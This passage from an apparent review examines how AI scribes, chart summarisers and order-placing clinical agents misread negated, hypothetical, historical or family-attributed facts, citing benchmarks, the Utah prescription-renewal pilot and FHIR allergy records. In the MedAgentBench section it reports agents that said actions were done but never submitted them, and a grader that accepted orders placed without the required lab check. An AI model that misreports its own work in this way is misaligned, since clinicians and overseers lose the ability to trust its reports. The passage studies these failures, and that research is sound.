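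People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. A doctor who has just seen the patient can also compare the draft with memory, while a colleague who opens the chart a month later has only the text.

### Errors in notes written from consultations

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, most of them recorded with actors playing the patients. They tried 18 set-ups on 25 transcripts each, and 50 doctors checked the results sentence by sentence. They counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All the authors worked for Tortus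 AI, and the first prompts came from its note-writing product.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

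Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 were negations of a clinically relevant fact, or about one for every eight notes. Asgari and colleagues considered this the most worrying type, because most of these errors were in the plan and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. A reader who has only the note cannot tell whether a negation in it is correct.

One revised prompt reduced major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. It told the model to include "ALL important negations", to state in every note whether the patient had drug allergies, and to give a problem's status as "unknown" if it was unclear from the transcript. Several instructions changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

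Another change made the notes worse. When the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from that list, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. One plausible reason is that separating a fact from the conversation removes the context that shows whom it is about and how certain it is.

GPT-4 is now an old model. *One note in three*, the other 2026 paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues, examines three commercial scribes. They wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, most of them in August 2026. None of the consultations involved real patients receiving care. One AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error the first model considered important. In 177 notes, or 31.3%, at least one of these errors was not refuted.

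Several groups of errors involved a change of status. A finding in this table is one report of an error that survived the panel.

| Change | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange |
| Invented counselling or answers to questions nobody asked | 20 | 8 | Advice on aspirin's risks, when the doctor had only asked about earlier advice |
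| Disease assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | A grandmother's cancer recorded as the mother's |
| Symptom or sign recorded as denied | 16 | 4 | Swelling and redness in a patient with inflamed knees |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics listed as two prescriptions |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A thumb splint the doctor had decided against |

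These counts overstate the number of separate mistakes because different searches often found the same one. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings come from about 265 distinct errors. The wrong-relative errors all come from one consultation, so they show that a current scribe can make this mistake but not how often it does.

The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medications that the notes left out or got wrong. In one consultation about chest pain, the recording missed the patient's answer to the allergy question, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. This turned an unknown into a present condition and could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

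The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. The panel had instructions to reject any suspected error that someone could reasonably defend, and it flagged 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. When one of the panel's models instead looked for anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it flagged 96.5%. Clinicians seemed closer to the second standard, since they saw 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected and judged all of them genuine. Published hallucination rates also vary widely, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research.

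The number of plans or possibilities counted as wrongly written up as done or definite depends especially on the standard used. The searches found 552 suspected cases, and the panel kept 25. It kept almost as many cases, 24, in which a denial was changed to a report or a report to a denial, from only 167 suspected. It is usually possible to argue that "likely" was close enough to a diagnosis, but there is little room to argue about whether a note contradicts "no swelling".

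Omission rates look more stable when studies count the same thing. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot in which physicians rated 356 drafts of their own notes, reported omissions in 18%. Neither figure counts pertinent negatives separately, so how often a scribe drops a denial of chest pain remains unknown.

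### Errors in summaries of existing charts

A scribe works from one conversation, while a chart summary draws on notes from days or years of care and has to leave out far more. In Kahl, Frieden and colleagues' *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians at UC San Diego tried the summary tool built into Epic's record software and commented on 147 summaries in August and September 2024. Their comments included 46 reports of missing information and five of hallucinations. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate, although the cardiology note had described it as severe.

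The tool used the first version of GPT-4 and could take in only 8,192 tokens, so it sometimes left out whole notes. Newer models can take in much more text. But physicians also complained about how the tool handled facts in notes it did summarise, and a higher token limit wouldn't fix that.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions in 25 summaries of hospital stays written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model. Their program ranks the sentences in a patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include their content in a summary, then lists the top sentences that the summary doesn't cover. Two physicians reviewed ten candidates for each summary. On average, at least one physician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 2.8, so even specialists with the whole record often disagree about what a summary needs.

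The program learned what matters from 5,000 hospital stays and the summaries clinicians wrote of them. So it may rank a pertinent negative low if clinicians usually omit such findings, even when this patient's next doctor would want to know.

Stanford has tested a summariser in daily use. Over ten weeks it produced 1,274 daily summaries, according to TechTarget, and physicians used its text in the final paperwork for 57% of 384 discharges. Stanford University (2026) points out that they could have ignored it. Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They saw no potential for harm in about 88% and rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators concluded that this summary posed no risk.

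### Training a summariser with a hallucination detector

In May 2026, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tried to train these errors out of a model. The task was to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a summary.
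2. A detector marks statements that the doctor's account does not support.
3. The model revises those statements, and the detector checks the new version. This repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a set limit.
4. The first and revised versions form a pair, and further training makes the model favour text like the revised version.

One of the two detectors, MedCAT, matches medical terms in the summary to terms in the source. The other is a language model with a prompt based on guidelines called MedAlign. Clinicians then counted the errors in summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. A reversed negation would count as a "contradicted fact", which is a statement that conflicts with the source.

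| Method | All hallucinations | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29 | 8 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 2 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 1 |
| Revision with the MedAlign prompt | 22 | 5 |
| Training on MedCAT pairs | 15 | 8 |
| Training on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 7 |

Training on the pairs halved the total number of errors but left the number of contradictions unchanged, so their share of the errors rose from about a quarter to just over half. Revision with MedCAT had removed nearly all the contradictions, yet the trained model did not learn to avoid them. The counts are too small to explain why, but they show that the hallucination rate can fall without progress on the errors that matter most for assertion status.

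Training directly on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians also use facts from outside the account of the hospital stay when they write these summaries, so the model probably learned to add details that were not in its source. GPT-5, a larger model, still produced 36 hallucinations when given only a prompt.

Another approach is to copy the text instead of rewriting it. Landes, Rao and colleagues' *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) describes a program that copies whole sentences from the notes and links each one to its source. "Possible early pneumonia" would then keep the word "possible". However, copying does not preserve a status that depends on a heading such as "Family History".

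### Comparison with clinicians' own summaries

Doctors make these mistakes too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one of the two collections, more than half the discrepancies were missing facts. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. The audit used a different standard from the one that gave 31.3% for AI scribes, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether doctors or AI scribes are more accurate.

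Studies in which the same reviewers judge both physicians' and models' summaries give a better comparison. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians in San Francisco reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. The model's summaries had 2.91 errors each and the physicians' had 1.82. Individual errors were about equally harmful, but because the model made more of them, its summaries scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Reviewers still rated the two about equal in overall quality, finding the model's more concise and the physicians' more complete.

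In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, senior physicians judged the AI summaries more complete than the physicians' after both had been edited. The editors were resident doctors in New York, who spent ten minutes on a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary. But the senior physicians rated the edited physician summaries freer of errors and invented content in 26% of comparisons, and the edited AI summaries in only 9.5%, so a quick edit did not remove all the model's mistakes.

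Those physicians attributed many of the mistakes to awkward wording or to events in the wrong order, which can make a past condition look current. The tool summarised each note, then each day, then the changes between days, because its models could not process all the notes from a hospital stay at once. Models that can do so don't need these steps.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts brought major errors below human rates, but the comparison is uneven. They compare only their major errors with an earlier study's count of all errors, which was one error and four omissions per human-written note. With minor omissions included, the 25 notes generated with their revised prompt left out 84 facts, or 3.4 per note. Notes that their own clinicians wrote from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

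Results from emergency departments have improved over time. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (December 2024), reviewers scored a model's notes below physicians' for correctness (4.52 against 4.90 out of 5) and safety (4.06 against 4.50). *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (July 2026) reported higher scores for the model on accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The later study tested one-line summaries, a different task, so better models may explain only part of the change.

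On this evidence, an AI draft is a reasonable alternative to a hurried doctor's summary if someone checks it against the record. The case is weaker for an agent that acts on its own summary, because the comparisons rate overall accuracy, and a summary that scores well can still attribute the mother's reaction to the patient.

### How an error spreads into later notes

A wrong summary on a screen disappears when the doctor closes it. Once it is in the chart, it becomes part of the record that others read. In the invented case, the error could spread like this:

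1. A model drafts a summary of the visit and writes "pneumonia" for "possible early pneumonia".
2. The doctor signs it without noticing the change.
3. At the next visit, another doctor copies the list of recent illnesses into a new note.
4. An agent summarises the latest notes and reports that the patient recently had pneumonia.

The agent in step 4 read the text correctly. A program that compared its summary with the latest notes would find the statement well supported. Only someone who went back to the X-ray result would see the word "possible".

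Copying is common enough to make this a realistic risk. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive notes in hospital records. Some copying is automatic. At the New York hospitals that Small and colleagues describe, software inserts the doctors' running summary of each stay into the discharge summary. Doctors are supposed to edit the text before the patient leaves, but if nobody does, a wrong status from the second day will reach the final document.

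AI-written text can already feed other AI tools in this way. At Stanford it goes into discharge documents, and in San Diego Epic's tool summarised notes that included discharge summaries. An Epic spokesperson said the company's patient summaries were used more than 16 million times a month, according to a January 2026 article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP*. None of the studies described here tracked an AI-written error from one note to the next, so how often such errors carry over is unknown.

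Copying also weakens the protection that repeated mentions seem to have given SySTR, the surveillance program that used ConText. Repeated mentions can correct a misreading only if they are independent. If clinicians copied "pneumonia" from the first of four notes into the other three, an agent that counts mentions will be more confident of the diagnosis, although the only evidence is one uncertain X-ray.

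## Placing orders from plans, conditions and past treatment

An agent that places orders must decide which statements in a record still call for action. Doctors also write down treatments that they are only considering, that depend on a test result, or that ended long ago. Each of these statements names a drug, and an agent that misreads the drug's status may order it.

| The note | What the doctor meant | Misreading | Resulting order |
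|---|---|---|---|
| "Will consider a statin" | No decision yet | The doctor has decided | A cholesterol drug that nobody prescribed |
| "Give potassium if low" | Test first, then perhaps treat | Treat now | Potassium without a test |
| "Warfarin stopped in May" | Past treatment | Current treatment | A renewed blood thinner |
| "Pneumonia ruled out" | The patient doesn't have it | The patient has it | An antibiotic for a disease that isn't there |

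The last row is an ordinary negation error, the kind researchers have measured most. The other rows involve drugs and plans, which many of the tests described earlier left out. The i2b2 task, for instance, covered only medical problems, so a good score on it doesn't show that a system can tell whether a plan has been decided on or is only an idea.

With plans, unlike symptoms, an agent also has to work out whether the doctor decided on the treatment, whether any stated condition has been met, and whether someone has already carried out the plan. The agent usually can't answer the last two questions from the note, because they depend on what happened after the doctor wrote it.

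The error may also be in the note before the agent reads it. In Fox and colleagues' audit of AI scribes, a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions. An agent that read such a note correctly could still order both.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a week after the visit in the invented note, a nurse asks an agent to carry out whatever is now due. A new blood test shows a potassium level of 3.3. The agent has to judge the status of each relevant phrase before it orders anything.

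| Text | Status | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Takes furosemide" | Present when the doctor wrote it | Search the medication orders to see whether she still takes it |
| "Potassium 3.8 today" | Present then, historical now | Search for a newer result and find 3.3 |
| "If it falls below 3.5" | Hypothetical then, true now | Compare 3.3 with 3.5 |
| "give potassium chloride 20 mEq by mouth" | Planned, not given | Check that nobody has ordered it already, then create the order |

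In *PhysicianBench*, an agent orders a medication with a single tool call, whose main arguments are the patient, drug, dose and frequency. None of these is meant for a condition such as "if it falls below 3.5", so the agent has to check whether the condition is met before making the call. The finished order looks the same whether or not the agent checked.

An agent that skipped the comparison could have ordered potassium on the day of the visit, when the level was 3.8. One dose would probably be harmless, but the same mistake with insulin or a blood thinner could be serious.

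If there is no new result, the agent should order a test or ask someone. But missing values are easy to mishandle. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* that one malformed search term can return an empty result without warning. In a *MedAgentBench* task about magnesium, the agent has to answer −1 if there is no measurement from the last 24 hours. If a program used the same convention for potassium and then compared −1 with 3.5, it would treat the missing result as a low level.

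### From errors per mention to errors per report

Chapman and colleagues' test of ConText shows how small error rates add up. ConText missed 23 negated mentions and wrongly negated 23 others, which makes 46 errors in 1,620 mentions, or 2.8%. The 90 reports had an average of 18 mentions each. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one negation error in a report would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0284)^18 = 0.40

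About 40% of reports would then contain an error. Errors probably cluster in difficult reports, which would lower the figure. It would be highest, at 46 of the 90 reports (51%), if no report had more than one error.

ConText also made 55 errors about historical conditions, nine about hypothetical ones and four about whose condition it was. If each of its 114 total errors fell on a different mention, the error rate would be 7% and, by the same formula, 73% of reports would contain an error.

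Newer systems make fewer errors per mention, but an agent may read a patient's whole record rather than one report. The table applies the formula to illustrative error rates.

| Errors per mention | Chance of at least one error in 18 mentions | In 200 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 40% | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

Most of these errors would never affect an order, because most mentions have nothing to do with it. The surveillance program that used ConText could also tolerate a fairly high rate, partly because reports tend to repeat common symptoms. Suppose that a report mentions a cough three times, that each reading has an independent 2.8% chance of being wrong, and that the program follows the majority. It then goes wrong only if at least two of the readings are wrong:

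3 × 0.0284² × (1 − 0.0284) + 0.0284³ = 0.0024

This is about a twelfth of the error rate for a single mention. An order often lacks that protection. Only line 7 of the invented note gives a potassium threshold, so an agent that misreads it can't correct the mistake from the rest of the note.

### MedAgentBench

Two benchmarks from Stanford test whether agents can place orders in a simulated record system. For MedAgentBench, which appeared in January 2025, two physicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, such as looking up a test result, recording a blood pressure and ordering a referral. The agent works with the records of 100 patients on a FHIR server. It can use nine functions and has at most eight rounds to finish each task. Half the tasks only require finding information, and MedAgentBench classes the other half as tasks that change the record.

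| Model | All tasks | Finding information | Changing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |

The table shows three of the 12 models tested, including the best one on each measure. All 12 are now old. Many failures had nothing to do with medicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the required output format in 54% of cases, and other models wrote a sentence where the grader accepted only a number. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a second version of MedAgentBench has a refined prompt, tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure.

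In the potassium task mentioned earlier, the clinician's instruction includes the condition, and the hospital supplies the dosing rule of 10 mEq for every 0.1 below 3.5. At a level of 3.1, this rule gives 40 mEq, twice the fixed dose in line 7 of the invented note. MedAgentBench doesn't test what an agent does when a hospital rule and a doctor's note disagree, because its records contain no free-text notes.

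MedAgentBench's grader also can't detect when an agent carries out "give potassium if low" without looking up the potassium level, because it checks what the agent ordered but not whether the agent looked at the result first. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) took correct runs and deleted the step in which the agent looked up the laboratory result, leaving the order in place. The grader accepted all 38 altered runs.

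Ghafouri then used a stricter checker to examine 1,260 unaltered runs by two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B. A quarter of the runs broke at least one rule. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, wrong orders, and actions that the agent reported as done but never submitted. The grader had already failed most of these runs. The checker flagged only nine of the 587 runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the result that justified this.

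The blind spot therefore inflated these scores only slightly. But agents had few chances to make the more dangerous error, because only three of the original 300 tasks require a drug order. Ghafouri had to add 15 more to study medication errors.

MedAgentBench tests almost nothing else about assertion status. It leaves out orders for drugs to take as needed. The remaining drug orders have a date, description, route, frequency and dose, but no field that shows whether the patient later stopped the drug. Diagnoses have a name, a code and a start date, so an agent can't tell from these fields whether a doctor later ruled one out.

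### PhysicianBench

PhysicianBench, published in May 2026, is much closer to a doctor's work. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations, in which a specialist reads a patient's record and answers a question from the patient's own doctor. The tasks cover 21 specialties and need an average of 27 tool calls each. The records include clinical notes. The server saves each order, so the graders can check which orders exist at the end.

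| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in all three attempts | One attempt, prescribing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 14.1% |

Stronger models have come out since then and would probably score higher. The scoring is also strict, because the agent has to pass all of the roughly seven checkpoints in each task. If the checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of the tasks.

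Averaged over the 12 models, clinical reasoning accounted for 50% of the failed checkpoints, carrying out actions for 19%, documentation for 18% and finding data for 12%. In the two models examined more closely, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the reasoning was more often incomplete than wrong, for example because it left out a dose or a monitoring plan. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the right action in their note but never created the order.

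Some failures did involve assertion status. Claude Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid), although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. The researchers did not count such errors separately, so the share of failures caused by misread status is unknown.

The records also limit what PhysicianBench can show about this. To protect privacy, a language model rewrote the notes in a different style while preserving their clinical meaning. The rewriting may have removed some of the shorthand and loose phrasing that cause status errors. PhysicianBench also deleted some diagnoses and drugs from the structured data and added plausible but irrelevant ones. A drug list may therefore not match a note, as often happens in real records, but no category of checkpoint measures whether the agent notices the mismatch.

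### The referral that nobody ordered

PhysicianBench describes one failed run by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol. Her coded problem list did not specify the cause, but a telephone note described the condition as secondary and attributed it to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent found this note and called it "very informative".

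It then wrote that she most likely had the primary form, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail, citing her high level of renin (an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure), so it recommended a new drug, fludrocortisone. PhysicianBench notes that the drug isn't indicated in the secondary form and can raise blood pressure and lower potassium.

According to PhysicianBench, the agent's written plan also included an urgent cardiology referral that the agent never ordered. The chart would then describe a referral that was never made, and a doctor who read it later might assume that a cardiologist was already expecting the patient.

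However, the part of the plan that the researchers reprint makes the referral conditional on her blood pressure still being poorly controlled after four to six weeks. The agent's closing summary also makes the referral depend on her blood pressure. On that wording, the agent was right not to order a referral yet. The full plan was more than 14,000 bytes long and may have included an urgent referral elsewhere. If it did not, the researchers mistook a conditional plan for a decision, and an agent that satisfied them would have ordered the referral too early.

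### What agents may already order or renew

Whether a wrong order reaches a patient depends partly on whether a person has to approve it first. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. At the third level, a person has to approve each order the software prepares before it goes out. At the fourth, the software can act within set limits without case-by-case approval.

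Companies are still testing many of the newer agents. Landi (2026) reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that these agents navigate record systems and insurers' websites to handle referrals and prior authorisations (an insurer's approval before treatment). Ardic's November review, *Clinical AI agents* (2026), found relatively little research that followed clinical agents in routine care.

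Utah has gone further. Since January 2026, a chatbot made by the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions there under an agreement that waives some state rules. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at 192, for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The chatbot can only renew existing prescriptions. Human review decreases in three stages:

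1. Doctors check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Doctors check each renewal afterwards.
3. The system works alone and refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it.

Under Liu and Liu's definition, the system reaches the fourth level at stage 2, because checking an order after it has been placed does not authorise it.

Accounts differ on how long the first two stages last. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, says they cover the first 250 patients and the next 1,000. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the same numbers to requests in each group of medicines, which would keep doctors involved for much longer.

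In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to halt the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied in April that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. Doctors were still reviewing them in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Utah has since approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs.

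A renewal service has to determine whether the patient should still be taking the drug. Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their medical history and uses a national pharmacy database to confirm that they have a valid prescription. That database may not show that a doctor told the patient to stop, since the instruction may exist only in a note or in the patient's memory. Some renewals also depend on test results, like the potassium order in line 7. Nonalgorithmic cites levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, which both require blood tests for safe use.

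The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August found no public evidence that the system could access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They pointed out that its rules can't refer a case to a doctor based on information the system never receives.

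Patients made 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they would make up at least 2% of its completed renewals. The published figures don't include the reasons for the disagreements, so it is unclear whether any involved a drug that the patient's doctor had stopped.

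## Flagging allergies and contraindications

Before ordering a drug, an agent also has to check that it is safe for the patient. Misreading an allergy's status can cause harm by making the agent too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose the doctor in the invented note decides to treat the possible pneumonia in line 6 with amoxicillin. An agent that reads line 5 as a current penicillin allergy will block a suitable drug. Ignoring all old reactions would avoid that error, but the agent would also give penicillin to another patient who nearly died from her last dose.

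Wrong allergy labels are the more common problem. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (Molloy, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a review of how hospitals remove these labels, links them to less suitable treatment, drug-resistant infections and longer hospital stays. It reports that more than 95% of patients with a penicillin allergy label can take penicillins without a reaction. The share is somewhat lower in European studies, where full testing disproves 77% to 91% of penicillin labels, according to *Impact Assessment of the Allergy Fact Checker*.

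Missing a real allergy is rarer but can be much worse. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* reports 18.6 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, per 100,000 exposures to antimicrobial drugs at one institution. That rate covers all patients and is presumably higher among those who have reacted before.

### Entries that are easy to misread

Some prompts for language models don't distinguish a patient with no known allergies from one whom nobody asked. In *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025), the prompt for extracting allergies includes an example in which "No Known Allergies to Drugs" becomes an empty list. A prompt in *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2024) requires "N/A" both when the patient denies having allergies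 and when the text mentions none. In *RxEval* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues instead told their model to write "Unknown" if the note had no allergy information, which gives an agent that receives this output a reason to ask the patient.

**A disproved allergy can stay in the record or return to it.** Molloy and colleagues cite a study in which 28% of patients still had the penicillin label after passing an oral challenge, a supervised test dose. Removed labels also come back, for example when a hospital imports another hospital's records, so the newest entry in a chart may rest on evidence that predates the test. Molloy and colleagues put the share of patients who get the label back at about 7%, while *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history* reports 36% to 49% of inpatients within a year.

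Nobody has tested the woman in the invented note, but she took amoxicillin two years ago without a reaction. To use that fact, a program has to connect two sentences and identify amoxicillin as a penicillin, and ConText can do neither.

Many "allergies" in medical records are intolerances, which are side effects that don't involve the immune system, such as itching from opioids or diarrhoea after an antibiotic. A doctor might choose another drug to spare the patient the discomfort, but would seldom withhold the only effective one. An agent often can't tell from the record whether a reaction was an intolerance or an allergy, because 30% to 50% of allergy labels lack the details needed to judge the risk, according to Molloy and colleagues.

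**A relative's reaction.** The patient's mother had the facial swelling in line 4, so lisinopril doesn't belong on the patient's own allergy list. The doctor should still know about it before prescribing lisinopril for the patient's heart failure. Such swelling is a known side effect of the drug and usually means little for relatives, but some families have an inherited swelling disorder that makes such drugs dangerous. Anaesthetists also ask about relatives, because a life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetics runs in families. A program that discards every mention labelled "someone else's", as SySTR did, would lose this warning.

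HL7 distinguishes an allergy, which is particular to one person, from a reaction that anyone would have in the same circumstances, such as an interaction between a drug and a disease. Contraindications of the second kind can change with the patient's condition. Potassium chloride is appropriate for the woman in the invented note when her potassium is 3.3 but could be dangerous if it were already high. A permanent list can't show whether a drug is safe at the time of an order, so an agent has to check again before each one.

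A drug's risk can also depend on whether the patient still has a disease. *RxSafeBench* (2025), a test of drug safety in simulated consultations, describes a model that recommends Lyrica for nerve pain and overlooks the patient's history of heart disease. An agent that interpreted "History of CHF" as resolved heart failure could make the same mistake.

### How FHIR records an allergy

FHIR's record type for allergies is AllergyIntolerance. Its code field contains either a substance or a negative statement such as "No known allergy", and its verificationStatus field shows how certain the entry is.

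| Situation | Code | verificationStatus |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy, objectively verified | Penicillin | confirmed |
| Suspected penicillin allergy | Penicillin | unconfirmed |
| Penicillin allergy, disproved | Penicillin | refuted |
| Patient asked, no allergies known | No known allergy | confirmed |
| No allergies known until someone found one | No known allergy | refuted |
| Nobody asked | No allergy record; an empty list with the reason "not asked" | – |

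An agent has to read an allergy record's code and verification status together. "No known allergy" marked "confirmed" means that the patient has no known allergies, and HL7 accepted a correction to its US guide that makes this the right status. "Refuted" usually means that the patient does not have the allergy. But when someone discovers a new allergy, HL7 requires the old "No known allergy" record to change to "refuted", which means that the patient does have an allergy. A program that skips all refuted records will correctly ignore a refuted penicillin allergy, but it will also miss this sign that there is an allergy to look for.

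Under HL7's rules, refuted allergies must stay visible, which helps stop a colleague from adding them again. In HL7's current draft, marking an allergy "refuted" requires enough clinical certainty to invalidate the entry, but this "might or might not include testing".

Filtering by status is also risky. Oracle advises developers of safety software not to search for allergies by status, because the field isn't required. An agent that requested only confirmed allergies would miss every entry with no status and every suspected allergy. HL7 wants clinicians to record suspected substances as "unconfirmed" so that software can check orders against them.

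FHIR can represent line 5 quite well. A clinician could create an unconfirmed penicillin entry that includes both the rash at age 6 and the later course of amoxicillin with no reaction. A separate field, criticality, records how likely the allergy is to cause significant harm. HL7 distinguishes this from the severity of a past reaction. For example, moderate difficulty breathing has high criticality, while a severe rash has low.

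All this helps only if someone enters the allergy. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, a study of records in Madrid, found five drug allergies that appeared in free-text notes but in neither the hospital's nor the primary care system's allergy list. Ordinary alerts may miss those allergies, which is the best argument for having a language model read the notes.

### "Allergic to" in the i2b2 data

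The 2010 i2b2 collection, the main one for testing assertion status, is little help in judging whether a system reads allergies correctly. Its annotators labelled "allergic to" sometimes as present and sometimes as conditional, so no system could learn a consistent answer. Clark and colleagues found this inconsistency in both the training and test notes.

Both labels make sense. The patient has the allergy all the time but reacts only after taking the drug. A classifier trained on examples of "allergic" with both labels will give the word little weight for either. This may partly explain why MITRE's system missed so many conditional mentions. In 24% of those misses, it had detected a relevant clue, such as the name of a drug, but had given it too little weight.

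### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts if real problems are rare. For example, if 20 of 1,000 orders have a true contraindication, an agent with 95% recall and 95% specificity would raise about 19 true alerts and 49 false ones.

| | Contraindicated | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent warns | 19 | 49 |
| Agent stays silent | 1 | 931 |

The agent finds 19 of the 20 dangerous orders, but it also warns about 49 of the 980 safe ones (5%). Its precision is 19/(19 + 49), or 28%, so nearly three in four warnings are false. To reach 80% precision with the same recall, it would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

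Real conflicts can be much rarer than this. In *Natural Language Processing for Enhanced Clinical Decision Support in Allergy Verification*, Botero-Aguirre and García-Rivera (2025) trained a BERT-type model to find drug names and reactions in Spanish allergy histories, then compared the results with 80,917 prescriptions at a Colombian hospital. A pharmacist's review found 103 prescriptions, about one in 790, for drugs listed as allergies in the patient's record. The model caught 78 of them and raised 19 false alarms, a precision of 80%. Its specificity was 99.98%, and at a specificity of 95% it would have raised about 4,000 false alarms.

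That model has no negation detection and treats every allergy it finds as real. This probably works because it reads allergy histories, which mostly name drugs the patient has reacted to. Ordinary notes also name drugs the patient tolerates, so the same shortcut would cause many more false alarms there.

Prescribers override most of the drug allergy alerts they already get. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts they received in 2023. An earlier review it cites found override rates between 44% and 97% elsewhere.

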